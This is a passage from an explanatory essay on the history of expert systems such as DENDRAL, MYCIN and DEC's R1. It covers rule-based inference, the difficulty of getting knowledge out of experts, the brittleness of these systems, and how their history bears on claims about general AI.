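# Why expert systems rose and collapsed, and what their history can tell us about claims for general AI

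## What expert systems were and what was promised for them

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in one field by applying rules that human specialists have supplied. Researchers at American universities built the first ones in the late 1960s and the 1970s, for jobs such as working out a molecule's structure or choosing an antibiotic. Companies took up the method in the 1980s to configure computer orders, find faults in machinery and handle financial work, and governments in Japan and Europe funded large research programmes around it. By the early 1990s expert systems had lost most of their market and most of their credibility as the way to achieve machine intelligence.

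The term "expert system" was always used loosely. In *Expert Systems*, an article about how far expectations had run ahead of practice, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) defined such systems as programs that "apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise" to solving problems.

### The parts of the program

A rule is an if-then statement that gives a conclusion to draw or an action to take when certain conditions hold. MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, had one that reads roughly as follows in English: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is a bacteroides. The knowledge base is the stored collection of such rules, together with facts about the field. MYCIN's grew to about 500 rules, as van Melle records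 in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

The inference engine is the general part of the program, which decides which rules to apply to a case. MYCIN's engine contained nothing about medicine, so the Stanford group could remove the infection rules and keep the rest, which they called EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". An expert system sold without its knowledge, for the buyer to fill with rules, is called a shell. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, dates the age of the shell from EMYCIN.

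A knowledge engineer questions the expert, writes the answers down as rules, runs the program on some cases, and takes its wrong answers back to the expert with more questions. The job title comes from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whom Nils Nilsson introduced as the father of expert systems when interviewing him for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum recalls describing his chemistry program to the British researcher Donald Michie in 1968. Michie called the work "epistemological engineering", and Feigenbaum shortened this to "knowledge engineering" to make it easier to pronounce.

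### One case, worked in two directions

An engine can run the same rules from either end. Take four invented rules about a household radiator:

- Rule 1: If the radiator is cold at the top and warm at the bottom, then it contains air.
- Rule 2: If the pressure gauge reads below 1 bar, then the heating system is short of water.
- Rule 3: If the radiator contains air and the system is short of water, then top up the system and bleed the radiator.
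- Rule 4: If the radiator is warm at the top and cold at the bottom, then it contains sludge and needs flushing.

The householder's radiator is cold at the top and warm at the bottom, and the gauge reads 0.6 bar.

Backward chaining starts from a question, here whether to top up the system and bleed the radiator. The engine looks for a rule whose "then" part would answer it and finds Rule 3. Neither of that rule's two conditions is known yet, so each becomes a smaller question. To establish whether the radiator contains air, the engine finds Rule 1. No rule concludes anything about which end of a radiator is warm, so the program has to ask the householder, who answers that the top is cold and the bottom warm. Rule 1 now applies, and the engine concludes that the radiator contains air. To establish whether the system is short of water, the engine finds Rule 2, asks for the gauge reading, gets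 0.6 bar and concludes that it is. Both conditions of Rule 3 hold, so the answer is yes. The program asked for three things and never tried Rule 4.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The householder types them all in at the outset and answers no questions after that. The engine compares all four rules with this list of facts and finds that Rules 1 and 2 match. It fires one of them, say Rule 1, and adds "contains air" to the list. It compares again, fires Rule 2 and adds "short of water". Rule 3 now matches, and firing it produces the instruction to top up and bleed. On the next pass nothing new matches, so the program stops with that instruction as its conclusion.

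MYCIN used backward chaining, which suits a consultation. A doctor could report any number of facts about a patient, most of them irrelevant. MYCIN worked back from the identity of the organism, so it asked only for facts needed by a rule still under consideration. It discarded any rule with a condition already known to be false, and if the doctor could not answer a question, it ignored the rule that had prompted the question.

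R1, the program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure orders for its VAX computers, chained forward. This suited the task because the order arrived complete and there was no short list of finished computers to test one by one. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes a cycle in which the engine finds every rule whose conditions match the partial configuration, executes one, and repeats. R1 then had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration itself. A typical order in a two-month trial had 90 components, and R1 executed rules 1,056 times to configure it, using two and a half minutes of computer time. The rules' conditions were specific enough that R1 almost never had to undo a step, except when arranging modules along one of the machine's data channels, where it sometimes had to generate several arrangements before one fitted.

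Medical evidence is seldom certain, so MYCIN gave each fact a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). When a rule had several conditions, the engine took the lowest of their numbers and multiplied it by the rule's own strength. If the laboratory was only 0.8 sure that an organism was anaerobic, the bacteroides rule, with a strength of 0.6, yielded 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Feigenbaum called the scheme ad hoc but simple. It let MYCIN keep several hypotheses at once. In one consultation that van Melle reproduces, MYCIN rated E. coli at 0.74 and bacteroides at 0.7, and listed six weaker candidates.

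Doctors could also challenge the program's reasoning. Typing WHY in reply to a question brought up the rule that MYCIN was trying to apply, and typing it again moved one step up the chain of rules towards the original goal. Typing HOW brought up the rules behind a conclusion the program had already reached. This feature took the programmers fairly little work, because the rule itself served as the explanation.

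### The idea that knowledge is the source of power

Much earlier work in artificial intelligence had looked for general reasoning methods that would work in any field. The design of expert systems reflected Feigenbaum's argument that a program's skill comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from the power of its inference method. As he put it, "in the knowledge is the power". He based this partly on human ability, since people are the best general problem-solvers known but are weak outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

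The first example was DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan began at Stanford in 1965. Its task was to work out how the atoms in a compound connect, given the compound's formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which an instrument breaks the molecule. DENDRAL inferred from the spectrum which substructures were probably present, then generated every arrangement of atoms that fitted those constraints. Finally, it predicted the spectrum of each candidate and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the measured spectrum.

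*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the number of possible structures for one compound, C20H43N, as successive constraints are applied. The limits of three-dimensional space alone leave 42,867,912. Knowing how many bonds each atom can form cuts that to 14,715,814, rules for reading the mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792, and general chemical principles cut it to 1,074,648. Rules for reading a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum then leave one.

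That last step is weaker evidence than it looks, because NMR is a second instrument. Feigenbaum himself said of a similar case that the team added a new source of data along with the knowledge to read it. A chemist who knew every rule in the program but had no NMR reading would still have faced a million candidates. The generating stage also relied on a combinatorial algorithm, which was mathematically proved to produce every structure exactly once and was hardly specialist knowledge. Still, DENDRAL's skill did closely follow its knowledge. It rivalled human experts at reading instrument data only for the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied rules, and within those families it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts.

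MYCIN was a purer example of a program that relied on its rules rather than on an elegant algorithm. It used only backward chaining through a few hundred rules, and in an early trial most members of an expert panel rated its decisions as good as their own in 90 percent of cases.

The nearest thing to a controlled experiment was PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease that used the same engine as MYCIN with different rules. The Stanford group removed MYCIN's infection rules and added 55 rules that they and a lung specialist had drawn from 100 patient records. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert readings between about 90 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a severity rating one grade off counted as a match. The work took less than 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of the knowledge engineers' time. People understandably found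 this persuasive, but both programs made diagnoses from a manageable set of findings, so their success didn't show whether a simple engine would be enough for other kinds of tasks.

### From the laboratory to the market

Expert system shells moved quickly from expensive research machines to personal computers. Funding followed, much of it in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan for computers that would reason, learn and understand speech. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) put the Japanese government's seed money at about $450 million over ten years, with industry expected to match or double it. Britain answered with the £350 million Alvey programme, and the European Community had its own programme.

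| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Work on DENDRAL begins at Stanford |
| 1972 | Work on MYCIN begins at Stanford |
| 1977 | Feigenbaum presents knowledge engineering as a craft and reports on PUFF |
| About 1979 | EMYCIN appears and becomes the pattern for commercial shells |
| 1980 | DEC has R1 in regular use |
| October 1981 | Japan announces the Fifth Generation project |
| 1982 | The project's institute opens in Tokyo; the Alvey Report appears in Britain |
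| 1987 | Lenat and Feigenbaum publish a plan for reaching human-level breadth of knowledge |
| 1989 | Shadbolt reports that the technology has barely spread beyond Britain's 100 largest listed companies |
| Early 1990s | The market contracts, and the ten years planned for the Fifth Generation run out |

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Enthusiasts in the 1980s made three separate claims for expert systems. The same authors often made all three, so readers could easily take evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

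The most modest claim was that a few hundred rules could match a specialist in a single field. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that a program could reach competence in many useful tasks "with only 50-1000 if/then rules". PUFF, MYCIN and R1 all fall inside that range. By competence they meant the level of a typical practitioner, and they thought a program would need about as many rules again to get most of the way to a full expert. Popular writing dropped this distinction. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, told magazine readers that the reasoning power of such machines often "matches or exceeds" that of the humans who instructed them.

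Advocates also claimed that expert systems would spread through business. Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared the machines of the day to the hand-built motor cars of 1890, and described Japan's plan to mass-produce machines that would raise the productivity of professionals and clerks "by orders of magnitude". By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum were citing "over a thousand profitable expert systems". In 1988 Feigenbaum, McCorduck and H. Penny Nii published a book of company cases, *The Rise of the Expert Company*, which left the Los Angeles Times reviewer with little doubt that artificial intelligence was changing how some major American corporations worked. Feigenbaum was not neutral, because he had co-founded two companies that sold such software.

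Expert systems had some commercial success, but on a smaller scale than promised. Of the six landmark systems that Shadbolt names, four never got past the prototype stage. He also quotes Alan Bundy, a British researcher who admitted in 1987 that he was surprised how many commercially interesting problems could be solved with fewer than 100 rules on a personal computer. Bundy's typical example was a program that diagnoses faults in one piece of specialised hardware. A program like that can pay for itself without rivalling any specialist, so we can infer little from the spread of small systems about whether rules can capture expertise.

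The boldest claim was that enough knowledge would yield general intelligence. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to enter a very large amount of everyday knowledge into a machine by hand, until it knew enough to learn the rest by reading. Lenat's Cyc project had already begun the manual work. Entering the knowledge and reading might each take about a decade, "culminating in a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". After that, the system would have to make its own discoveries.

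This does not follow from DENDRAL or MYCIN. Those programs suggest that expert performance requires specialist knowledge, but the plan works only if knowledge is very nearly sufficient. Lenat and Feigenbaum recognised this gap and explicitly hypothesised that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated reasoning method that was still undiscovered, though nobody had tested this on anything broad. They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge that a program can store.

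They were also more candid about how confident they were than their reputation suggests. They called the evidence for the importance of specific knowledge overwhelming, but claimed only "suggestive evidence" that the whole programme could be finished within the century. They described expert systems themselves as a local maximum, a hill the field would have to come down from before it could climb higher.

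### Why people judge general AI claims by this episode

A general AI claim is a claim that a method will, or will not, reach human-level ability across most intellectual work. The definition covers sceptical claims as well as enthusiastic ones, and people made both in the 1980s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book for The New York Review of Books in 1983. He compared its promises with a 1958 statement by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, that machines could already think, learn and create, and would in the "visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Weizenbaum called that ambition "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago".

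Expert systems have since become a precedent of the same sort, and a more useful one than the boast of 1958. Their promoters published their promises, often with dates and sums of money, so anyone can check them. The method also worked before it disappointed. DEC shipped computers that R1 had configured, and some of the people who forecast general intelligence had built the working programs. Their history raises the question of how a method could do so well in narrow jobs and still fail to deliver the rest of what was promised. The same question arises whenever a new method does well in some jobs and its developers promise that it will do the rest.

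People cite the episode partly because they know how it ended. Weizenbaum's way of arguing is also limited, because a record of failed boasts is a reason to distrust the people who boast but doesn't show whether the next method has the same defect as the last one. To judge that, we need to know what went wrong with the rules, beginning with the work of getting them from the experts.

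## Getting knowledge out of experts

Knowledge elicitation means getting an expert's knowledge into a form a program can use. Writers of the period usually called it knowledge acquisition and complained about it from the beginning. Bruce Buchanan, who had helped build DENDRAL and MYCIN, passed on Donald Michie's estimate that a knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, including the time spent finding and correcting errors. MYCIN's 450 or so rules took two years, or about four a week, a pace that Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, called comparable. At two a week, the thousand rules that Lenat and Feigenbaum gave as the upper limit for competence in one field would take nearly ten years.

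### How R1 got its rules

DEC let customers pick components individually, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, and somebody had to work out how each one fitted together. The company had tried several times to automate this job with conventional programs and had failed. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) gives the fullest account of what happened next. McDermott visited DEC from Carnegie Mellon in December 1978 and spent several days learning the basics of configuration. His main informant was Dick Caruso, an engineer who had already divided the job into subtasks and described the kinds of action each required. Caruso also gave him two configuration manuals for the VAX-11/780. With these and an occasional telephone call, McDermott spent three person-months writing a prototype of about 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly.

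One of these rules has eight conditions, including that R1 is placing modules, that the chosen module is a multiplexer interface, and that enough suitable slots are free. When all eight hold, the rule's only action is to start a check for panel space.

McDermott extended R1 from simple orders to difficult ones using the same cycle as other builders of expert systems. He ran R1 on a batch of orders and showed the resulting diagrams to DEC's configuration experts. When an expert found a mistake, McDermott and the expert discussed it until they knew when R1's action was wrong and what it should do instead. According to McDermott, they always found an answer, and the discussion usually produced one rule that corrected the mistake and several others for related matters it had brought to the expert's mind. He added these rules and ran more orders.

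*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the Stanford group's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes much the same loop in six steps and adds a precaution. After each change, the knowledge engineer reran a library of old cases, often overnight, because a new rule could spoil an answer that had been right. The expert tried new cases only after the old ones came out correctly. The chapter describes this loop as time-consuming, but identifies the hardest part as the earlier work of helping the expert name the field's concepts and organise them for problem-solving. On R1, Caruso had done much of that earlier work before McDermott arrived.

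### What the demonstration left out

About 60 people at DEC watched the R1 prototype in April 1979. They were interested, but none was convinced that it could be extended to complex orders. McDermott looked at the number and kinds of mistakes it made on harder orders, guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, and suggested that four or five months would be enough to add the rest. DEC took this as a commitment to deliver a program by the end of September that configured at least 75 percent of orders correctly. McDermott met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but R1 then had about 750 rules, while his guess had implied 500. As he put it, R1 had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

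| Date | Rules in R1 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | The prototype configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | McDermott has added rules for special situations |
| June 1980 | About 500 | Carnegie Mellon has rewritten the program |
| December 1980 | About 850 | About 100 new rules fill gaps that users reported, and 250 meet new demands |

DEC tested the September version of R1 on its 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which concerned details so fine that the people who normally configured systems didn't work them out. Since the 12 mistakes affected at most 12 orders, R1 configured at least 38 of the 50 correctly, or 76 percent. The experts were extremely impressed, and DEC began regular use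 in January 1980.

Between May and December 1980, staff at DEC's assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of the orders that R1 processed. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a data-entry mistake, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in R1's own knowledge, so such faults affected roughly 24 percent of orders. This matches the earlier rate of 12 mistakes in 50 orders, though partly by luck, since the classes were only roughly equal and the average order had become more complicated. Still, months of corrections had not made R1 noticeably more reliable on the orders then arriving, and people at DEC had expected it to get at least 90 percent right by that time. McDermott explained that R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers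 could place.

The labour or money needed to make a system handle one more kind of case is easy to underestimate, and R1's history suggests why. An early rule covers something that occurs in most orders. A later one may cover a combination of parts that turns up once a month, yet somebody still has to notice the mistake, find an expert, agree on the remedy and test it. Each additional correct order can therefore take more labour even if each rule takes the same amount.

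Rule counts are only a rough measure of this. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in early 1980, they cut it from 750 rules to about 500, even though the new version did slightly more. They dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been reached, about 50 that fetched component data, and about 150 more by merging duplicates and simplifying. The rewriting took four person-months, longer than the prototype had. Some of the growth from 250 rules to 750 was therefore padding. Nobody similarly rewrote the 250-rule prototype, so we can't say how much of the two-to-one ratio would remain. The ratio is at least in the same direction as Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate of the extra rules that separate an expert from a practitioner.

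Each addition to R1 also took fairly little work. In the autumn of 1980, two people spent about three months adding 100 rules so that R1 could plan the layout of cabinets in a room. Like most of R1's other new abilities, this required little change to the existing rules. The total work grew because the list of things to add kept growing. By the end of the year, DEC had a group of 12 people looking after the program, which kept expanding for years under the name XCON.

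Anyone judging a demonstration has to allow for this. The April prototype showed that rules suited the task, and the visitors rightly concluded only that. Even the person who had written every rule misjudged how many were missing. DEC learned more from the 50 orders, because customers rather than McDermott had chosen them, and still more from eight months of complaints. Bobrow and colleagues generally allowed a few months for a small demonstration, and years of calendar time and tens of worker-years for a large system fit for use.

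### Four explanations for the slowness

Critics of expert systems attributed the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts to tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had argued that people know more than they can tell, as a cyclist can balance without being able to say how. In 1986 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, applied a similar idea to expert systems. They argued that beginners follow rules, but experts respond to a whole situation because it resembles others they have met. In their view, experts pressed for rules will give the ones they followed as beginners, and a program built on those will never become more than competent. The sociologist Harry Collins had studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found that none succeeded from written instructions alone, and the ones that did succeed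 had been in contact with people who had already built one.

The research's funders heard such doubts quite early. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls a British meeting in the early 1980s where eminent cognitive psychologists told enthusiastic computer scientists that modelling human expertise was unlikely to be effective or useful.

R1 partly supports their view. For two of the subtasks, DEC's experts insisted they had told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. They were wrong, and the 1980 version needed about 25 rules in place of the procedures. McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply what was missing only when they saw the program go wrong without it. Once they saw the error, though, they could say what the program should have done, whereas Polanyi's cyclist can't say what he should have done even after a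 fall. DEC's experts could not list all their knowledge on request, but that is a smaller obstacle than knowledge nobody can put into words.

MYCIN's results are also evidence against the Dreyfuses' ceiling. In a test that Buchanan describes, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing that some came from a computer. They accepted MYCIN's recommendations in 52 of 80 judgements, compared with 34 to 50 for the five Stanford faculty members and 24 for a student. MYCIN's lead over the infectious disease experts was not statistically significant, but a program limited to a beginner's rules should have finished near the student. However, the program and the doctors all worked from written case descriptions. Somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record, and tacit skill may matter most at that stage.

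A second explanation is that experts disagree. Schlumberger, an oil services company, built a program called the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of the rock around a borehole. Its developers discovered late in the project that the expert behind their first knowledge base worked in a very different style from many others in the field. Xerox found such differences earlier in its work on Pride, a program for designing the parts that move paper through a copier. Some of its engineers could produce plausible designs but not check them, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. As Bobrow and colleagues recount, the team wrote a document of more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, and had the experts correct it before anyone wrote code. MYCIN's builders handled disagreement among the several physicians who contributed by letting only one at a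 time, known as the "czar", change the rules.

All this took time, and a program that reflects one person's habits may struggle to find users. But disagreement among experts can't be the main reason the work was slow, because projects that relied on a single authority were slow too. INTERNIST, a program for diagnosis across much of internal medicine, took one eminent internist more than ten years of full-time work, with help from colleagues and students.

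The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the people asking the questions, through long fieldwork among builders of expert systems. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she argued that the builders systematically left things out when they described their own work. She connected this habit with the selective way they questioned experts, and with the programs' failures, which the builders regarded as purely technical. They tended to rely on one expert and to ignore tacit knowledge. Some builders took such criticism seriously. Buchanan, one of MYCIN's creators, wrote *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (1989) with Forsythe, and it describes pitfalls in both interviewing technique and the ideas behind it.

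An episode from R1 fits her account well. About a fifth of DEC's orders arrived incomplete, and adding the missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. In July 1980 a plant manager complained about this. When the plant received an incomplete order, its technicians assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they had no use for a diagram full of parts that nobody had ordered. The complaint shocked McDermott, who had learned how to configure orders but not what the plant did with incomplete ones. He and two DEC employees fixed the problem in less than a person-month, with about 50 rules. Forsythe's explanation therefore accounts better for what the builders missed than for why the work took so long.

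Daniel Roy put more of the blame on the notation. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a paper for an MIT course, he argues that engineers failed to express their own idea of knowledge largely because the available forms were so restrictive. MYCIN offers some support for this. When the Stanford group built a tutoring program on top of its rules, students could not understand or remember many of them without the causes that justified them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN's rules, traces this difficulty to what the rule writers had left unstated, including the models of disease from which the rules derived.

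The remaining explanation is poor tools, which were a large part of the problem early on. The first version of DENDRAL stored the atomic weight of carbon inside program code, so adding an element meant editing the code. Moving such facts into simple lists made additions trivial. MYCIN's separate knowledge base made getting knowledge from experts easier still, but *Knowledge Engineering* concedes that it helped less than the group had hoped. The designers had assumed that an expert could write a rule without looking at the others. Better software did remove the clerical work, but experts often wanted to see similar rules before deciding how strong a new one should be, and sometimes they had to understand how the engine would use it.

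### Programs that did the interviewing

If the cycle was slow because it needed two people, a program might replace one of them. Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS at Stanford in the 1970s to let a doctor correct MYCIN without a knowledge engineer. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) reasoned that experts find it hard to say in general what a program ought to know, but much easier to look at one wrong answer, with all the facts and rules behind it, and say what they know that would have prevented it.

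In his worked example, MYCIN has listed two organisms as likely causes of an infection. The expert says that one of them, a pseudomonas, is wrong and that two others are missing. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to the pseudomonas, which applied only because MYCIN had failed to establish the organism's general category. It then displays the two rules that might have established the category and prompts the expert to say whether either should have applied. The expert says no, so a rule must be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for one that would place the organism in the category Enterobacteriaceae.

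The expert types a rule with two conditions, which TEIRESIAS at first misinterprets as four. After the expert corrects this, TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with existing ones on the same subject. Most of those that have conditions on the infection and the culture site also have one on how the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS offers to add that condition, and the expert agrees. When TEIRESIAS reruns the case, all three errors are gone because the new conclusion blocks the faulty inference and allows another rule to identify the two missing organisms.

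It is an impressive exchange, but Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a single rule from a working knowledge base. He was open about this, and acknowledged that TEIRESIAS suited the late stages of a project, when one or a few rules might be missing. It was little help at the start, when whole areas of the field were still blank and there were no similar rules to compare. The specialists who worked on MYCIN never used the complete TEIRESIAS program routinely, though much of it survived inside EMYCIN. A later Stanford program, ROGET, tackled the early stage by asking about the structure of a new field. Its questions drew on what its designers knew of other knowledge bases, such as the distinction between hard evidence from instruments and soft evidence from a patient's own report.

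Repertory grids came from clinical psychology, where George Kelly had devised them in the 1950s to study how people see the world. The expert considers three items, such as diseases, and names a way in which two are alike and the third differs. The expert then rates every disease on that scale and repeats the process with another three. Software compares the ratings, shows which distinctions go together and can suggest rules. Grids help the expert name and organise the concepts of a field, the task TEIRESIAS handled worst. But a grid records differences between things, so it is better suited to choosing among known diagnoses than to a job like R1's, where each step depends on earlier ones.

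Many researchers worked on the problem. When Gaines and John Boose organised a workshop on knowledge acquisition for about 40 specialists in 1986, they received some 120 papers and over 400 requests to attend. By 2000, researchers had presented more than 1,000 papers at that series and its offshoots. Gaines, who had worked on grid software for years, judged by then that expertise could be transferred in some fields, but he wrote that the large-scale transfer that had excited industry in the 1980s had "failed to materialize". If inadequate tools had been the main obstacle, fifteen years of building better ones should have made more difference. Programs that learned rules from recorded cases could avoid the interview, but in the 1970s many fields had no large collection of cases.

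### Fields that people had already written down

Defenders of expert systems reasonably replied that many useful fields are narrow and well documented, and that elicitation worked in them. R1 is the best example. It gained 500 rules in five months, or more than 20 a week, while Michie thought two a week was normal. Some of those rules were redundant and many still contained errors, so the true gap is smaller, but still large. McDermott had manuals, a helpful engineer who had already analysed the task, and a subject in which a part either fits or doesn't.

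One reason such fields are easier, according to Gaines, is that a government code, company procedure or equipment manual already sets rules for the work, so the knowledge engineer doesn't have to infer them from what experts do. Experts are still needed, because written rules are rarely complete and people need help interpreting them. There were successes in factory work too. Engineers at the drug company Eli Lilly reported that within a few weeks, an expert system monitoring fermentation was reaching the same conclusions as their specialist, Phil. They said it saved him 40 hours a month, and his colleagues called it "Phil in a box". This is the company's own account, but it describes a program that took over real work.

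By 1986 experienced builders were choosing problems for which the knowledge was easier to get. Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that take an expert an hour or two and come up routinely, and warned against any that depend heavily on common sense. They turned down a request for a program to design device controllers because every controller was different. This was sensible engineering, but if builders take only the fields in which knowledge is easy to get, a long list of working systems is no evidence that more effort would produce them in other fields.

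McDermott saw that R1 owed a lot to this kind of selection, although in his case it was mostly luck. DEC's more pressing problem in 1978 was its older PDP-11 family, but he and his colleague chose the VAX-11/780 instead. The PDP-11 family had more than ten times as many components as the VAX and looser constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott thought that if they had begun with a PDP-11, R1 would probably never have found a home at DEC.

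## Why expert systems failed on cases outside their rules

Builders made their knowledge bases easier to fill by choosing narrow, well-documented fields, but they couldn't choose the cases users would bring. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance, often without warning, on cases the system was not prepared for. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. In his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), he called expert systems brittle because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually gave no sign that a case lay outside it.

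Expert systems failed on cases outside their rules in several ways. A program could lack the terms to describe a case, or have the terms but no rule for it. A rule could fire even though a condition it depended on, which nobody had written down, didn't hold. A program could also have no way to identify cases its rules didn't cover, so it gave an answer anyway.

### Missing words and missing rules

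MYCIN worked from a fixed list of 120 organisms. The list did not include the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, because scientists understood them only after the program was finished. According to McCarthy, MYCIN displayed the message "unrecognized response" when given new bacteria. This did not help the doctor, but it did little harm because the program's failure was obvious.

Adding an organism to MYCIN meant recording its properties, including its sensitivity to each drug, which was tedious but straightforward. Other gaps in the vocabulary were more fundamental. MYCIN collected many facts about the current patient, but its rules could not refer to patients in general, so it never compared two people's infections. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the Stanford group's book on MYCIN, acknowledges that unsuitable concepts were harder to repair than a faulty rule.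 The builders were always tempted to add more rules first, so they were slow to discover that the concepts were at fault.

An expert system could not relate two facts without a rule that connected them. MYCIN had entries for a patient's sex and for pregnancy, but it still needed a rule saying that a male patient is not pregnant. It also had to apply that rule as soon as it had the patient's sex. Otherwise it could start on a rule about pregnant patients and ask a man's doctor several pointless questions before reaching the pregnancy condition. No specialist would think to mention this in an interview. Each gap was easy to fill once somebody noticed it, but there were a great many of them, and R1's users were still reporting missing rules at the end of its first year.

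### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A rule can be correct for the cases it covers and still mislead in others. David Heckerman, who had worked on medical expert systems at Stanford, gives an invented example in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article from the early 1990s. Neighbours telephone a Mr Holmes to say his burglar alarm is sounding. A program has a rule that an alarm points to a burglary, with a strength of 0.99. Then the radio reports an earthquake, and Holmes remembers reading that earthquakes can set off the alarm, so he now thinks a burglary less likely. The program instead rates a burglary more likely, because the earthquake raises its certainty that the alarm sounded, and the alarm rule passes that increase on to the burglary.

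The rule assumes that nothing else has set off the alarm. Heckerman's probabilities for the story show how much this assumption matters. The chance of a burglary on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000. A sounding alarm raises it to about 1 in 107, but only to about 1 in 2,100 if Holmes also knows that there has been an earthquake.

A knowledge engineer might add a rule that an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. But a news report of an earthquake would then lower the estimate even when no alarm had sounded. To get every situation right with rules alone, the engineer would need a rule for each combination of observations. Holmes has three possible observations, two telephone calls and a newscast, which makes eight combinations, and ten observations would make 1,024.

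People leave such conditions out because, by convention, they mention only the exceptions. McCarthy illustrated this with a bird cage. If a customer orders a cage and gets one without a top, a judge would let him refuse to pay, even though nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the builder adds a needless top, the customer has to pay in full unless he said beforehand that the bird couldn't fly. Experts presumably follow the same convention with knowledge engineers, so the rules they give hold only when nothing unusual is going on. R1 had a fault of this kind. It completed incomplete orders because its rules were written on the assumption that the plant wanted a diagram of a complete computer.

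### The cholera patient

McCarthy used MYCIN's advice on cholera as an example of a program with no record of where its knowledge ends. If a doctor enters that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommends only two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, with no treatment for the diarrhoea. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up because his damaged intestines would keep losing fluid.

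None of MYCIN's rules about tetracycline was wrong. The doctors who supplied its knowledge had considered what each treatment would do to a patient, but the rules only linked findings to drugs. MYCIN made no prognosis, so it could not compare how fast the drug would work with how fast the disease would progress. McCarthy thought the problem extended beyond MYCIN. The AI systems he knew of described an event by the new situation it produced, so they had no convenient way to represent an infection and its treatment happening at the same time.

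MYCIN's builders had intended it for blood infections and meningitis, but the program did not warn the doctor that cholera was outside its scope. A single rule screening out intestinal infections would have prevented this particular mistake. MYCIN's only test of whether it could handle a case was whether it could process the words. It produced an error message for Legionnaires' disease because it lacked the name, but it accepted the cholera case because it had the name of the bacterium.

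Bobrow and colleagues saw the same omission in expert systems of MYCIN's type, whose knowledge bases often did not include their own limits. They wanted the knowledge engineer and the expert to define when the knowledge stops applying. This is sensible, but the earlier difficulty remains, because someone has to think of cholera before they can write a rule that excludes it.

### How MYCIN added up evidence

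The way MYCIN calculated certainty factors, the numbers beside its conclusions, made them a poor warning to doctors that a case was unfamiliar.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). With strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between the conclusion and certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total never exceeds 1.

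If one rule uses a laboratory report and the other uses a ward note copied from that report, the note adds no information. The answer should stay at 0.6, but the formula still produces 0.8. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died in the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Together they should be very convincing, but much less so if all three come from one telephone interview. The formula treats both cases the same way. It also turns many pieces of weak evidence into near certainty, since ten rules with a strength of only 0.2 each combine to 0.89.

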